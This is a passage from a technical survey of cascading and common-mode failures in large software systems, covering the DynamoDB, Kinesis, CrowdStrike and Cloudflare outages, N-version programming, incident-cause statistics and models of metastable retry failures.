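Removing one slow server is a good decision because users no longer wait for its answers and the fleet loses only half a server's capacity. But removing 30 overloads the remaining 70, even though the fleet could carry its load with the slow servers included. Some of the 70 then miss their own deadlines, and Google describes the result as a domino effect that can take down every copy. Google notes that a server can also fail a health check because it has run out of threads, even when it isn't short of processor time.

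### DynamoDB in September 2015

Storage servers can also take themselves out of service, as they did in the DynamoDB outage of 20 September 2015. DynamoDB splits each table into partitions and spreads them over many servers. Each server regularly requests its membership, the list of partitions it should hold, from a metadata service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a server that receives no response in time stops accepting customers' requests and retries the membership request. This is a reasonable precaution for one server, which might otherwise use an outdated list.

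The lists had grown over the previous months because many customers had adopted a new feature that let them look up data in additional ways. The feature needed its own partitions, which could quickly double or triple a large table's share of the lists. Preparing some answers now took almost the full time limit, but AWS was not monitoring the size of the lists closely enough to notice.

At 2:19 AM Pacific time, a brief network fault affected some of the storage servers:

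1. These servers all requested their lists at the same time.
2. The metadata service slowed down, so some answers missed the time limit.
3. The servers that were still waiting withdrew and repeated their requests, which kept the metadata service overloaded.
4. Servers that the network fault had not affected made their routine requests, got no answer in time and also withdrew.
5. Some servers that had received their lists failed the next check and withdrew again.

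Customers' error rate rose sharply within 18 minutes and settled at about 55%. Engineers tried to add capacity to the metadata service, but it was too overloaded to process their commands. OpenAI's control planes had the same problem nine years later. At 5:06 the engineers decided to pause requests to the service, which allowed them to add the capacity. Most customers could use DynamoDB normally by 7:10.

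AWS lengthened the time limit and made the servers send requests less often. It also planned to run many metadata services, each serving only part of the fleet, so that an overload in one could not make every storage server withdraw.

### Kinesis in July 2024

By 2024 AWS was moving its Kinesis cells to a new design, in which a management system monitored each cell's servers and divided the shards (portions of the data streams) among them. AWS had tested the system extensively and used it in many cells for months. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024) describes how the system failed on 30 July 2024 in a cell used only by AWS's own services. Unlike other cells, this one had a very large number of shards that carried very little data.

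A routine software update began at 9:09 AM Pacific time. As each server went out of service for the update, the management system moved its shards to other servers. The system balanced the work by measures such as the amount of data, so a nearly empty shard counted as almost no work, and a few servers ended up with a huge number of these shards.

They could still process the data. But each server also regularly sent the management system a status message covering every shard it held, and the messages from these few servers became very large. They took so long to send and process that they delayed messages from some other servers. The management system then wrongly classed healthy servers as unhealthy and moved their shards elsewhere. The many moves overloaded a component that sets up secure connections. Requests to the cell began to slow down and fail at 2:45 PM, more than five hours after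 the update started.

According to *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026), which presents a tool for finding such failures before release, the servers that received the shards also began to send oversized messages, so the management system removed them too. This would explain how the failure sustained itself, but AWS does not mention this step, and the researchers had no access to the source code.

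Engineers reduced the flow of less urgent data into the cell and added capacity for secure connections, and the cell was back to normal at 9:37 PM. The other cells had worked throughout, so dividing Kinesis had limited the damage. But several AWS services depended on the failed cell, including the one that stores customers' logs. Some customers had set their programs to wait whenever they couldn't write to a log, and the waiting programs could not respond to health checks.

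### Limits on automatic repair

The number of servers that seem to have failed is useful evidence, but a system that checks each server separately doesn't use it. If one server in a fleet of 1,000 stops responding, it is probably broken, and moving its work adds only 0.1% to the load on the others. If 300 stop responding within a minute, they probably have a shared problem, such as a network fault or an overloaded health-check system, and moving their work would add 43% to the load on the rest.

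Some load balancers take account of this. AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* says that if every server fails its check at the same time, the load balancer sends traffic to all of them anyway. That rule alone would not help the fleet in the table, where only 30 of 100 servers are slow. After its load balancers flapped in October 2025, AWS promised to limit how much capacity failed checks can remove. Such a limit would take effect before every server had failed.

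Engineers can also override the checks during an outage. Slides from a 2023 USENIX conference describe how health checks had concentrated traffic on the few healthy machines. Engineers changed the checks to "ignore reality", which spread the connections across all the machines and broke the loop. But if 30 out of 100 servers really are dead, spreading traffic evenly sends 30% of requests to machines that can't answer.

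Moving work can cause a cascade even when the system has judged every server correctly. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had problems with Actions, its service for running automated jobs. GitHub (2026) reports that a routine update briefly reduced the number of running copies at one site. Traffic shifted to the other sites, which were already close to their limits, and errors spread across several clusters. Engineers reversed the update and confirmed that the new software was not at fault. A latent bug then slowed the recovery by making machines keep retrying jobs that were no longer valid instead of starting new ones. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

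GitHub decided to add spare capacity and to avoid reducing capacity during updates. The spare capacity a service needs depends on how many sites share the load. With s equal sites, the others can take over from a failed one only if each normally uses at most (s − 1)/s of its capacity, which is 50% for two sites and 67% for three.

Pausing automation can also cause failures when the pause ends. OpenAI (2026) reports an incident on 4 March 2026 that began after a protective mechanism paused some of the changes that assign machines to its AI models. Other automatic systems kept adding changes to the queue, based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many copies of the models out of service. Error rates stayed high for about 30 minutes, until engineers had reassigned machines by hand. OpenAI is adding safeguards to stop queued changes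 from running in large batches after a long pause.

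## One defect in every copy: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

On 19 July 2024, millions of Windows computers around the world crashed after receiving the same faulty file from CrowdStrike, a security company. In most of the outages described so far, overloaded machines worsened each other's problems, but here each computer would have crashed even if it had been the only one to receive the file.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

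CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A serious error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor with new code and with configuration files that describe new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new code goes first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent the configuration files, which the existing code reads, to all customers at once because attackers change their methods quickly.

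CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The new feature's definition allowed each attack description to check 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 values.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, but all of them had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value. A stress test passed too. CrowdStrike then released four descriptions of this type to customers in March and April, and these worked because they also had a wildcard in that field. As in Google's crash of June 2025, the faulty code did no harm until the wrong kind of data arrived:

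1. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with two new descriptions. One of them gave a specific value to look for in field 21.
2. A program called the Content Validator had approved the file, because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
3. The next time Windows notified a sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20.
4. It read whatever came after the list in memory and treated it as an address. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read.
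5. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had tested the first description of this type in a working sensor but relied on the validator for later ones. Loading the file on a single Windows computer would probably have exposed the fault.

### Withdrawal and repair

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The crashes affected only computers that ran a recent version of the sensor and downloaded the file in that time. Computers that came online later were unaffected, even if every machine around them had crashed, as one would expect of a common-mode failure.

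Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organizations, many of which run critical services. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), a CrowdStrike executive's statement to Congress, reports that the company's customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) and 43 of the 50 US states. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) quotes an insurer's estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

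Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The sensor starts early to catch malicious programs that also start early, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Some ran just long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to connect these by cable, since a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi. On the others, someone had to delete the file by hand, which might first require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted.

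CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the previous week's pre-outage level by 24 July and about 99% of that level by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was practically complete ten days after the outage.

### Organizations that depended on one another

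Interactions played a part only after the crashes, when organizations that relied on each other stopped at the same time. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used scans of hospitals' internet services that they were already running to detect ransomware attacks. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. About 58% of the hospital services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. The scans could not show whether staff had found other ways to work.

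Several of the largest US laboratory companies also had delays or could not process results, so a hospital whose own computers worked might still have waited for blood tests.

Delta Air Lines canceled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal four days after most other large carriers had nearly recovered, Fortune (2024) reported. Its staff had to repair each affected system by hand and then get the applications working together again. Delta's chief executive, quoted by CIO Dive, said one crew-tracking tool could not process the unprecedented number of changes caused by the shutdown. This overload was a second failure, set off by computers that had crashed independently of one another.

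### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the sensor so that it supplies all 21 values. The sensor now also checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash Windows. CrowdStrike added tests that use non-wildcard values in every field, and it now tests each new description individually before release.

These changes address one defect and others like it. CrowdStrike also began releasing its configuration files in stages and letting customers decide when to install them. Staged release limits the damage from defects nobody anticipated, but it delays protection against new attacks for customers who receive the files last.

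### Cloudflare's oversized file

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, had a common-mode failure. Its machines run a proxy, a program that receives each request and passes it on. Part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot, based on a list of traits called features. A database query produces this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine within minutes so that the company can respond to new bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

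At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database permissions, and the query began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy had reserved memory for 200, but the new file contained more than that. The proxy's code did not handle this error, so visitors to many websites saw error pages.

The engineers were changing the database one part at a time, and only the changed parts produced bad files, so for a while the network failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. This looked like an attack, and by coincidence Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down. The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent an older, correct file to the whole network and most traffic flowed normally. Cloudflare could repair its machines this way because, unlike many of the crashed Windows computers, they could still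 receive files.

An interaction failure followed here too. A backlog of people trying to log in, and their retries, overloaded Cloudflare's control panel from about 14:40 to 15:30.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and both went wrong at the same moment because they read the same file. The new version returned errors. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real visitors. Running two versions spared the customers on the old one who did not use the scores.

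Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the company had finished a large program of safety work, which included safer ways to change configurations. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented the November outage and another in December. But Cloudflare (2026) also traces an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change under the same program that automated a task engineers had previously done by hand.

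### The arithmetic of shared causes

Copies protect a service well against random faults, such as a broken disk. Suppose each copy has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, and the service stops only if all three copies fail. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail that day is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion.

Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that strikes all the copies, such as a faulty file. That cause has a chance of 0.0001, and when it strikes, every copy fails. The service will therefore stop about once in 10,000 days, which is 100,000 times as often. In general, if p is the chance that one copy fails and β is the share of its failures that are common to all n copies, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

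βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

| Copies | If all failures are independent | If a tenth are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 10,000 |

When copies share causes of failure, the second copy makes the service about ten times as reliable, but further copies add almost nothing. The first term of the formula doesn't contain n, so an operator can reduce it only by making shared causes rarer or by making the copies differ.

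The formula assumes that a shared cause affects every copy or none. Real causes often affect only some copies, as when CrowdStrike's file did not reach computers that were switched off. But β is close to 1 for a code defect in identical copies that all receive the same input.

### Separately written programs

One way to make copies differ is N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s. Separate programmers write several programs to the same specification, all the programs process each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

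*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

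Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people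 make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the random slips and leave the shared misconceptions.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment, calling the programming process casual, the tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before the final tests. They argued that a more disciplined process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson reported.

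Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their critics had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong whenever most of the programs fail together. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found that failures were not independent. One of the critics took part in it, and the programmers used a method closely related to the one the critics recommended. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that poor method explains the 1986 findings, though all these experiments used students and fairly small programs.

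The dispute was about independence, but programs can still be worth combining when they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a group of three voting together failed on 0.004%, about 17 times fewer. With independent failures, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million, 40 times lower still. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for extreme reliability, such as the billion hours (about 114,000 years) between failures expected of critical systems in airliners, but they never said it was useless. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could establish independence at that level.

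### The case for uniform software

N-version programming costs about N times as much as writing one program, so it is still used mostly in safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost and that people have begun experimenting with the method again. The benefit will depend on how often programs written by models share the same mistakes.

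Even if extra versions were free to write, operators would still have to test, update and repair them. In a uniform fleet, each improvement reaches every copy. Cloudflare restored most of its traffic with one file, and deleting the same file from each crashed Windows computer repaired it, though the work was tedious. With ten different security programs, customers would have needed separate instructions for each program's failure.

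Uniformity can also make a fleet safer. Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike's customers have a kind of "community immunity", because an attack on one of them gives the company information it can use to protect the rest. CrowdStrike benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound. The protection depends on sending new information to every customer quickly, and the same fast distribution let a bad file reach millions of computers in little more than an hour.

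Diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of failure. Suppose any one program has a 10% chance each year of a defect that stops every machine running it. A fleet with a single program stops completely about once in ten years. If the operator divides the fleet equally among ten programs whose defects are independent, the average loss is the same. Some part of the fleet then fails in 65% of years, but the chance that all ten parts fail in the same year is one in ten billion. In practice the result would be less favorable, since the programs would share some faults and the engineers would have less time to test each one.

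This exchange is worthwhile when losing everything at once is much worse than losing the same amount in pieces. That is often true of air travel or hospitals, where people can turn to another provider if only some have failed. An industry can get this benefit without any single organization running ten programs. Southwest and Alaska Airlines did not use CrowdStrike, and Fortune reported that they had relatively few cancellations that weekend while much of the industry struggled. Either airline may have been as uniform internally as Delta, but a defect in its security software would have left the other carriers flying.

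## How many cloud incidents come from interaction between components

The well-documented outages at AWS, Google and OpenAI show how interaction failures happen, but they are too few to show how common such failures are. To estimate that, researchers sort large numbers of incident reports by cause. The share they attribute to interaction ranges from about 6% to 37%, largely because they count different things.

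### Recent counts from AI services

The most recent usable count comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which sorted severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 by cause. The study had no category for interaction between components, but two of its smaller categories cover similar failures. Cross-system bugs, which engineers can fix only by changing several services, caused 6.3% of the incidents. Configuration updates caused another 6.4%, often because a change to one component made it incompatible with others.

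Together these make up about one incident in eight, though the true share of interaction failures could be higher or lower. Some of the configuration problems were version conflicts within a single configuration. But a traffic surge that hit a fixed limit also counted as a configuration problem, whatever caused the surge.

Chen and colleagues put each incident in only one category, and they could not publish the number of incidents because of company policy. Two of them labeled the incidents independently and reached an agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they repeated the labeling several times and reported the best round, so the score probably overstates how reliable the labels are.

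*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studies a Microsoft service that runs copies of language models and other AI models, so its data come closest to a fleet of identical components. The researchers labeled all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the software that runs the models, mainly as timeouts or exhausted resources. Some of these may have been retry storms, but the categories don't distinguish a server that is slow by itself from one that its clients have overloaded. When an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that came first in the incident summary.

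About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address customers use to reach a model, so failures rarely spread from one endpoint to another. But an endpoint can have many copies of the model behind it, and Ranganathan and colleagues did not report how many copies failed together.

### Mismatches between systems

Tang and colleagues, who described how Flink overloaded YARN, counted one kind of interaction failure directly. They read 20 recent public reports from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft's Azure and all 15 summaries that AWS had published by then. They attributed 11 of the 55 incidents, or 20%, to mismatches between systems that each worked correctly by their own specifications.

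In one of the 11 incidents, a deregistered monitor reported that Google's User-ID system was using no resources. The program that sets quotas treated the zero as the expected load and cut the system's quota. User-ID failed, and the outage spread to YouTube and Gmail. The 11 incidents lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight disrupted other services.

Tang and colleagues used a narrow definition that excludes resource contention, in which programs compete for the same hardware. It also excludes dependency failures, in which a service stops because another service it needs has broken down independently. A retry storm would qualify only if the systems had made conflicting assumptions.

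The researchers had to use their own judgment where reports were vague, and the sample is small. Even if the 55 incidents had been chosen at random, finding 11 would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 32%.

Conflicting assumptions also caused many of the incidents in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which studied all 112 severe Azure incidents caused by software bugs between March and September 2018. In 21% of the 112, components assumed different data formats. Most of these conflicts arose when a service changed the messages it exchanged with others. For example, a service that used to return an empty list when a search found nothing might start to return an error, which its existing clients can't handle.

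Timing bugs caused another 13%. Many of these were race conditions between machines, like the one that disabled DynamoDB in 2025. The largest group, at 31%, involved detecting and handling faults. When error-handling code contributed to an incident, it overreacted in 35% of cases and ignored the error in another 35%.

These percentages cover only incidents caused by software bugs, which made up about 40% of Azure's severe incidents in that period. Data-format bugs therefore caused about 8% of all severe incidents, and timing bugs about 5%. Both figures may be lower than at other companies. According to *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Microsoft's testing tools remove many kinds of bug before release, including some race conditions.

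### Overloads that sustain themselves

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Their total of 22 failures at 11 organizations apparently includes the garbage-collection failure they studied inside Twitter. AWS, Google and Azure had four each.

Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Load spikes helped trigger about 35% of them and engineers' errors about 45%, and 45% had more than one trigger. In over 55% of the failures, engineers used load shedding, deliberately rejecting some requests so that the system could complete the rest. The longest failure, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

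Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures by searching "hundreds" of reports for examples. They did not sample from a known total, so these figures don't give a rate. The only proportion they report is for AWS, where at least four of 15 major outages in about a decade were metastable. Those four occurred in April 2011, June 2014, September 2015 and December 2021.

The figure for load shedding is partly circular. Reports rarely state that an overload sustained itself, so the researchers looked for signs of it, one of which was that engineers had to shed load. Metastable failures that ended another way were harder to recognize and so less likely to be included. Retries may also be overrepresented, since they are a well-known sustaining effect and easy to spot in a report.

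The list may include some cases wrongly. Huang and colleagues marked several as only plausible because the reports did not make clear what had sustained the overload. The list may also be incomplete, because they looked for overload and could have missed failures like the oscillation that Farahbakhsh and colleagues described.

### One cause or several

Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues analyzed 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams in *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022). According to Satarin's slides on the paper (2023), dependency failures caused 16.4% of the incidents, code bugs 27.0% and configuration bugs 12.5%. These figures exclude about 35% of the incidents originally collected, because their postmortems (the reports engineers write afterward) were incomplete. If failures with complex causes are harder to write up, the study will have excluded a larger share of them than of simple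 bugs.

Dependency failures took longer to detect than most others. Wang, Bansal and colleagues explain in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* that some causes are hard to monitor automatically because a monitor would have to track the state of the whole system. In the same research, 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not have detected involved a dependency failure, but this figure deserves less weight because it represents only three of about seven incidents.

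Ghosh and colleagues, like Chen's and Ranganathan's teams, recorded a single cause for each incident. Dogga, Bansal and colleagues argue in *AutoARTS* that this is the wrong way to count. They spent more than four person-years on 2,051 serious incidents in 468 Azure services and recorded every contributing factor. Over 75% of the incidents had more than one factor, and the average was 3.6.

In one incident, a single customer sent a service 60 times the load that it could handle. The engineers had labeled the cause as load. Dogga and colleagues found several more factors:

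- Neither the customer's software nor the service limited the rate of requests.
- Code that handled the failed requests did not release the resources they had used.
- No monitor detected the early symptoms.
- The team could not see its own measurements during the outage, because they were stored with the failed service.

Someone who had to choose one cause for this incident could reasonably have picked overload, a code bug or a monitoring failure. Removing any one of several factors might have prevented it.

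When every factor is counted, a dependency contributed to 37% of the incidents, and trouble with changes in load contributed to 14%. The 37% is more than twice the 16.4% at Teams. The counting method probably explains much of the gap, though the services also differ and Dogga's category includes some problems at the boundary between teams. Dogga and colleagues also checked 1,241 of the labels that Microsoft's engineers had assigned and found 29% of them wrong, which casts doubt on any statistic that relies on engineers' own labels.

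### Why the shares cannot be combined

| Study | Incidents | Selection | Closest category to interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Number withheld; Microsoft's generative AI services | Severe, with a detailed cause | Bugs that require changes to several services | 6.3% |
| Dogga and colleagues | 2,051; Azure | Serious | A dependency contributed | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | 55; Google, Azure and AWS | Public reports | Mismatch between systems that each met their own specification | 20% |
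| Huang and colleagues | 15; AWS | Major outages with public summaries | Overload that outlasted its trigger | at least 27% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 152; Microsoft Teams | Severe, with a complete postmortem | A failed dependency was the main cause | 16.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 112; Azure | Severe, caused by a software bug | Conflicting data formats | 21% |
| | | | Timing bugs | 13% |

Tang's 20% and Huang's 27% can't be added to get the share of major outages that come from interaction, because both teams read AWS's summaries and one outage can be both a mismatch and a metastable failure. If Huang's four AWS outages are among Tang's 55 incidents, the two definitions together cover between 11 incidents, if all four are also among Tang's 11 mismatches, and 15, if none are. The combined share is then between 20% and 27%, plus any metastable failures among the Google and Azure reports.

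Overlap is a problem within a single study too. The shares of incidents in the ten main categories that Dogga and colleagues used add up to 237%, because most incidents belong to several.

Averaging 20% and 16.4% would not give a meaningful figure either, because Tang and colleagues excluded the failed dependencies that Ghosh and colleagues counted. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, covers 11 empirical studies of failures and warns that results from different studies are not comparable because the systems, workloads and measures all differ.

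Public reports also exaggerate whatever causes the worst outages. Suppose that interaction causes 5% of all incidents, but that an interaction failure is ten times as likely as any other to be serious enough for a public report. Its share of public reports will then be

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 34%.

The numbers are invented, but an effect of this kind would explain why *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* describes metastable failures as rare yet common among widely reported outages. The internal studies at Microsoft aren't limited to published incidents, but they too cover mainly severe ones, and all come from one company.

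### Reports that give no cause

Most public reports are of little use for counting incidents caused by interaction between components. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) examined failure reports from 2020 and found that AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. Its analysis of causes at Azure and Google excluded 122 outages, about 46% of the total, because the reports gave no cause. AWS's long summaries are much more useful, but there are very few.

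Reading the reports is also slow. Gunawi and colleagues covered hundreds of outages in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016). In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026), Chu, Ilager and colleagues note that such surveys relied on manual work or simple rules. They collected 3,087 reports from AWS, Azure and Google and tested whether language models could extract the details. At best, a model's category of root cause matched the human label on 74% of the labeled Azure reports. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But no model can recover a cause that the company left out, and Chu and colleagues found that AWS and Google did not publish detailed causes in the reports they collected.

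A better count may now be possible. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) published 950 incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, 911 of them with a root cause. They built the collection to test language models and did not calculate how many of the incidents came from interaction between components. They left out AWS because it had only 17 detailed reports.

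### Interaction among copies of one program

These researchers mostly counted interactions between different programs, and none counted failures among copies of one program separately. Tang's definition almost rules out copies, because they share a specification and their implementations of it can hardly differ unless an update leaves old and new versions running side by side. Retry storms often involve copies, but it may be unclear from a public report whether the clients that retried were all running the same software.

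At least three of the 15 AWS summaries that Tang and colleagues read describe copies of one program that caused trouble together: SimpleDB in 2014, DynamoDB in 2015 and Kinesis in 2020. That is a fifth of AWS's worst outages up to that time, but 15 outages at one company are far too few to estimate a general rate.

Researchers can't conclude that copies of a program are more prone to interaction failures than different programs are. Almost every large service runs on fleets of copies, so there is no comparable group of services without them.

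The studies also leave out disturbances that backoff or spare capacity contained before they caused an incident. Without data on these, nobody can calculate how often a disturbance in a fleet grows into an outage. Chen and colleagues provide some limited evidence. They found that 19.7% of the severe incidents in their sample ended without any action by engineers, in some cases because clients backed off and retried later. But Microsoft had already classed all of these incidents as severe, so they don't show how often disturbances are contained earlier.

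## Predicting and preventing collective failures in software

Engineers discovered most of the feedback loops behind large outages only after a service had gone down. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) repeats a challenge that Bronson and colleagues issued in 2021: "Can you predict the next metastable failure, rather than explain the last one?" Researchers can now predict some of these failures if they already know roughly where to look.

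### From a formula to a stress test

The obvious way to find a metastable failure is to overload a real service and watch whether it recovers. But each test can take a day or more, and the result depends on the load, the queue length, the timeout and the number of retries, so nobody can test every combination. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, use cheap methods to decide which expensive tests to run. An engineer first describes the service in a short program that replaces its actual work with a delay. The analysis then has four stages:

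1. A queueing model calculates the service's average behavior in seconds.
2. A simulation follows individual requests and takes minutes.
3. An emulator sends real messages over AWS's own infrastructure, but the server only sleeps for as long as the work would take. This takes hours.
4. Engineers run a stress test on the real service, using settings that the earlier stages predict will make it fail.

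Engineers use each stage to check the one before it, and when two stages disagree, they correct the simpler one. A few dozen simulations can check the results of many thousands of model calculations.

In one example, a server can complete 10 requests a second and clients send 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. The server normally runs at half its capacity, but retries can multiply the load by six, so its stable threshold is below two requests a second. In the queueing model, the tipping point was about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to retry.

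The simulation raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server was still stuck half an hour later, because a full queue took 15 seconds to clear and the server spent its time on requests whose clients had stopped waiting. The server recovered when the queue was limited to 35 requests, which took 3.5 seconds to clear, so every request that entered the queue got its answer in time.

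The emulator reproduced the failure, but retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. They write that the earlier stages have little practical value for service operators until a stress test confirms the results.

AWS already uses the method to advise teams on safer settings. Isaacs and colleagues simulated up to three services that depend on one another, and they acknowledge that memory use, which sustained the failure at Twitter, can be very hard to model. The method also can't find a loop that nobody has put into the model. Engineers could have used it to identify a queue that was too long, but they would have missed the loop between a load balancer and a temperature-control program unless somebody had included temperature.

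### What the mathematics of retries can predict

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* sets out the mathematics of the first stage. Its model describes a server with two numbers: u, the requests in the queue or in progress, and v, the requests waiting to be retried. A request is likely to time out if too many others are ahead of it. If the server completes μ requests a second and the timeout is τ seconds, the chance of a timeout is approximately

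r(u) = the sum, from i = 1 to u, of (μτ)^i × e^(−μτ) / i!

In the main example, the server can complete 10 requests a second, clients send 9.5, the timeout is nine seconds and clients retry up to three times. The server therefore completes 90 requests on average before a new request times out. By the formula, a new request has about a 2% chance of timing out when the queue length u is 70, 16% when it is 80 and 87% when it is 100. A slightly longer queue can therefore produce many more retries.

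The researchers use the model to calculate three things:

- **Which settings are dangerous.** With the other settings fixed, the server can get stuck if its queue has room for more than about 90 requests.
- **How long recovery takes.** The expected time rises sharply once the queue has room for about 75 requests.
- **How much load operators must remove.** Cutting the arrival rate from 9.5 to 8 requests a second lets the server recover quickly, which a simulation confirmed.

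A system is metastable if it quickly settles into one of two conditions, here an almost empty or an almost full queue, but takes far longer to move between them. A proof shows that even a full queue will eventually drain. In an example with two servers, calculation showed that the system would take about ten million seconds, or four months, to settle into its long-run pattern, although a plot of its behavior looked stable.

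The model assumes that times between events follow an exponential distribution and that only the current values of u and v matter. It also averages over individual retries. These simplifications made its predictions differ from the simulation's, so the researchers adjusted the inputs until the two agreed, for example by raising the timeout from 9 to 10.54 seconds. This adjustment can't correct mistakes in the simulation itself.

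*Modeling Metastability* represents work as tokens that move between queues in rounds, without using probabilities. In its retry example, a server completes three requests per round, and clients begin to resend requests when more than four are waiting. The system recovers from a burst of eight requests. After a burst of ten, it never recovers, even if no new requests arrive, because three retries replace the three requests completed in each round.

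Farahbakhsh and colleagues use this model to prove that metastability requires a feedback cycle. Without one, a system's output depends only on its inputs from the last few rounds, so a shock can't have a lasting effect. But a cycle isn't sufficient. An ordinary queue contains one, because the requests waiting now depend on those waiting a moment ago, yet it recovers by itself. They also give a procedure for finding every metastable state in their model, but they have applied it only to what they call "toy examples". They do not yet have a way to derive such a model from a real data center.

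### Joining separate tests into a cycle

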